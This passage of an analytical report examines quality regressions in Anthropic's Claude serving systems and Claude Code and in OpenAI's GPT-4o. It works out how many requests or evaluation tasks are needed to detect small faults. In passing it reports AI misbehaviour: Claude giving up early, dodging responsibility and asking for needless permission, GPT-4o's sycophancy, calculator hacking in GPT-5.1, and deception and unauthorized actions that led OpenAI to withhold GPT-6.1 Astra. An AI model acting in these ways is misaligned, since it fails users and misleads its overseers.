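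Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on Anthropic's status page, disclosed two of the bugs on September 9 and said that detailed community reports had helped isolate them.

Anthropic may have rolled back one update on too few models. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier notice about a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1's quality, from August 25 to 28. Anthropic blamed an update to its serving software and rolled it back for that model. The dates match those of the stray-character fault, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days. If it was the same fault, checking every model that had received the update could have ended it sooner.

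### How a small slice hides a large fault

At first the routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse those answers were, so suppose their failure rate rose from 5% to 10% while the rate for all other requests stayed at 5%. The overall failure rate would rise from 5% to 5.04%.

The sample-size formula for common failures is slightly different from the earlier one:

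n = 6.2 × (old rate × (1 − old rate) + new rate × (1 − new rate)) / (new rate − old rate)²

The earlier formula left out the two (1 − rate) factors because they are almost exactly 1 for rare harms. The results below again assume a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

| Comparison | Failure rate, old → new | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% affected | 5% → 5.04% | 3.7 million |
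| Only the affected kind, 0.8% of traffic | 5% → 10% | 341 of that kind, from about 43,000 overall |
| All requests, 16% affected | 5% → 5.8% | 9,900 |
| Only the affected kind, 16% of traffic | 5% → 10% | 341 of that kind, from about 2,100 overall |

When a fault affects a share s of requests, the difference in the overall rate is only s times the difference among the affected requests, so detecting it takes roughly 1/s² times as much data. Comparing only the affected kind of request avoids most of that increase, because the difference stays at full size and the team only has to wait for enough of those requests. With 100,000 requests a day in the canary group, comparing all requests would take 37 days, while comparing only the affected kind would take less than half a day.

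By August 31, when the share reached 16% in the worst hour, even a pooled comparison would have needed only about 10,000 requests per group. But the team would have needed graded production traffic, and Anthropic was not yet running its quality evaluations continuously on production systems.

The team doesn't know in advance which slice to examine, but it can examine many. If it divides the 5% false alarm limit among 100 slices, such as combinations of chip, server type, model and input length, the required sample size rises from 43,000 to about 117,000. That is still about one-thirtieth of the sample required for the pooled comparison. These figures assume independent requests, so sticky routing would increase all of them.

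The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of slice. If one router serves both groups, comparing them can't reveal a routing fault, because the fault affects both. To catch it, the team has to run a separate canary for the routing change or compare similar requests that went to different types of server.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic traced six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes in the product around the model:

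| Change | In effect, 2026 | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed a session after an hour's pause | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn |
| System prompt limited the length of text between tool calls and of final answers | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy output | Lower coding quality |

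Anthropic's tests detected the drawback of the change in reasoning effort, so the failure was in the decision to release it. The tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged the change worthwhile. Customers disagreed, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. A team that measured satisfaction by how many people switched back would have wrongly concluded that customers were content.

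The clearing bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Automated tests, and replays that send old messages one after another, normally run without such a pause, so they would not trigger it. Once triggered, the bug got worse as the user continued. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current task and kept editing code with less and less memory of why.

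Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers used. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of sessions go idle for an hour and the bug raises their failure rate from 5% to 10%. Detecting the increase by comparing all sessions would take about 25,000 sessions in each group. If another experiment suppresses the bug in nine out of ten of those idle sessions, only 1% of all sessions are still affected, and the comparison needs about 2.4 million per group. A team can guard against this by testing each change both with and without the other active experiments,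 and by giving some testers exactly what the public gets.

An ordinary system metric might have caught the bug without any grading. Each time the software deleted old reasoning, the next request could not reuse stored computation and had to process its input again. The bug made this happen on every turn of a resumed session instead of once, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early. The share of input reused in resumed sessions should therefore have dropped sharply after the change.

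### How many tasks a 3-point drop needs

The evaluations Anthropic ran before adding the length limits missed the 3% drop. Engineers found it only after the complaints, when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of those evaluations showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks an evaluation needs when both versions attempt the same ones. For 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, it is:

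n = 7.85 × (task variance + noise of version A / runs + noise of version B / runs) / (difference)²

The task variance measures how much the gap between the two versions varies from task to task. The noise is the randomness in each version's answers, and running each task several times averages it out. In Miller's example, the task variance is 1/9 and the answers have no noise, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 tasks. Coding agents' answers are less predictable. If each version's noise is 1/6, a value Miller uses elsewhere, and each task runs once, the number rises to about 3,900. With ten runs per task, about 1,260 tasks are enough, but each version then needs 12,600 runs.

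Two versions that differ by one instruction will probably agree more closely on which tasks are hard. At the extreme, the drop is the same on every task and the task variance is zero. The evaluation then needs about 2,900 runs of each version, whether that is 2,900 tasks run once or 290 tasks run ten times.

Miller's formula gives 13.2 points as the smallest difference that an evaluation of 198 tasks, each run once, can reliably detect. It would detect a 3-point drop only about 9% of the time. Anthropic hasn't said how large its evaluations were, so it isn't clear whether the original set was too small or contained the wrong tasks. It also hasn't said whether the 3% is in percentage points. If the drop was 3% of a score of 70, it was 2.1 points, and reliably detecting it with single runs would take about 7,900 tasks.

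Small samples are a common problem in published comparisons too. *evalci* (2026) introduces software for adding confidence intervals to evaluation results and reanalyzes a public leaderboard, where a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Outsiders who try to track quality have the same sample-size problem. One public tracker ran Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. If about half succeed, the 95% interval for a single day is about ±14 percentage points. A week of 350 runs narrows it to about ±5, still too wide to show a 3-point drop. The tracker's creator acknowledged on Hacker News that the daily intervals were not very useful, and said the runs would cost $100–150 a day at standard prices.

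### What user reports could and could not show

Users noticed all three regressions, but at very different speeds. The GPT-4o update reached everyone and was obvious within a few exchanges, so complaints arrived immediately. In both Anthropic cases, each fault reached only some users or some sessions. This diluted the complaints as well as the measurements, so early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback.

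Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, 2025, it didn't immediately suspect that day's routine load-balancing change. Labeling each complaint with the version, server type and settings behind it would help. Suppose 16% of requests go to the wrong servers and are twice as likely as other requests to bring a complaint. Of 200 complaints, about 55 would come from those servers, compared with 32 if misrouting had no effect, a gap of more than four standard errors. If only 0.8% of requests were affected, about 3 would come from those servers instead of 1 or 2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

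Some users collected better evidence than individual complaints. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had stopped researching code before changing it and instead edited it straight away (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026), an automatic check caught Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission about 10 times a day after early March, up from zero.

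Her analysis compared results before and after without a control group, so a change in her team's work could explain part of the shift. Part of the measured decline in reasoning may also have come from the logs. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, replying as bcherny, said that a February change had hidden the reasoning from the interface without altering it. The count of behaviors such as giving up early is less affected by this problem, and her team's check did what a canary grader would have done.

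The outside measurements reported in the press are weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Distinguishing these rates would take about 31,000 independent tasks per model, and Veracode compared models, while the faults were in the product. Nolan also reports that another security firm measured a 47% drop in code quality, but gives no sample size.

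### What the companies changed and whether it worked

| Case | Step that failed | Main changes announced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Choosing what to measure, then the release decision | Sycophancy evaluations before release; behavior problems can block a launch even when A/B results look good; an optional early test for volunteers |
| Claude, 2025 | Measuring quality on live traffic and by slice | More sensitive evaluations; continuous quality checks on production systems; better tools for investigating user reports |
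| Claude Code | The release decision on reasoning effort; test conditions unlike real use; too narrow a set of evaluations | More staff on the public version; broad evaluations for every system prompt change; waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce intelligence |

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. These findings are evidence that the model improved, but not that the new release process would stop a bad update.

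Later releases give more direct but mixed evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promise to let behavior block a launch. Calculator hacking reached users with GPT-5.1 even though an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and unauthorized actions, which fits the promise. But it released an update to GPT-6 Luna that made more factual errors than the previous version, although it had listed hallucination as a potentially blocking problem in 2025. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year, and HH had won its A/B test partly because more users came back.

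Anthropic's 2025 remedies were mostly for its serving systems. It says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that those systems were unaffected, which may mean the new monitoring worked. The next faults appeared in Claude Code, where internal use and evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users described. Anthropic had introduced a smaller fault on January 26, 2026 and rolled it back on January 28, according to a Hacker News post by a member of the Claude Code team, who thanked the person who had reported it.

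Anthropic reports one test of its 2026 remedies, in which it ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that contained the clearing bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now giving the reviewer access to more code. However, a test on one known bug doesn't show how many others the reviewer would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

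InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had reverted the length limits. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic attributed the drop to one added line in combination with other prompt changes and reverted only that line. The user's workaround reportedly improved results, but without a controlled comparison it is hard to tell how much the remaining instructions mattered.
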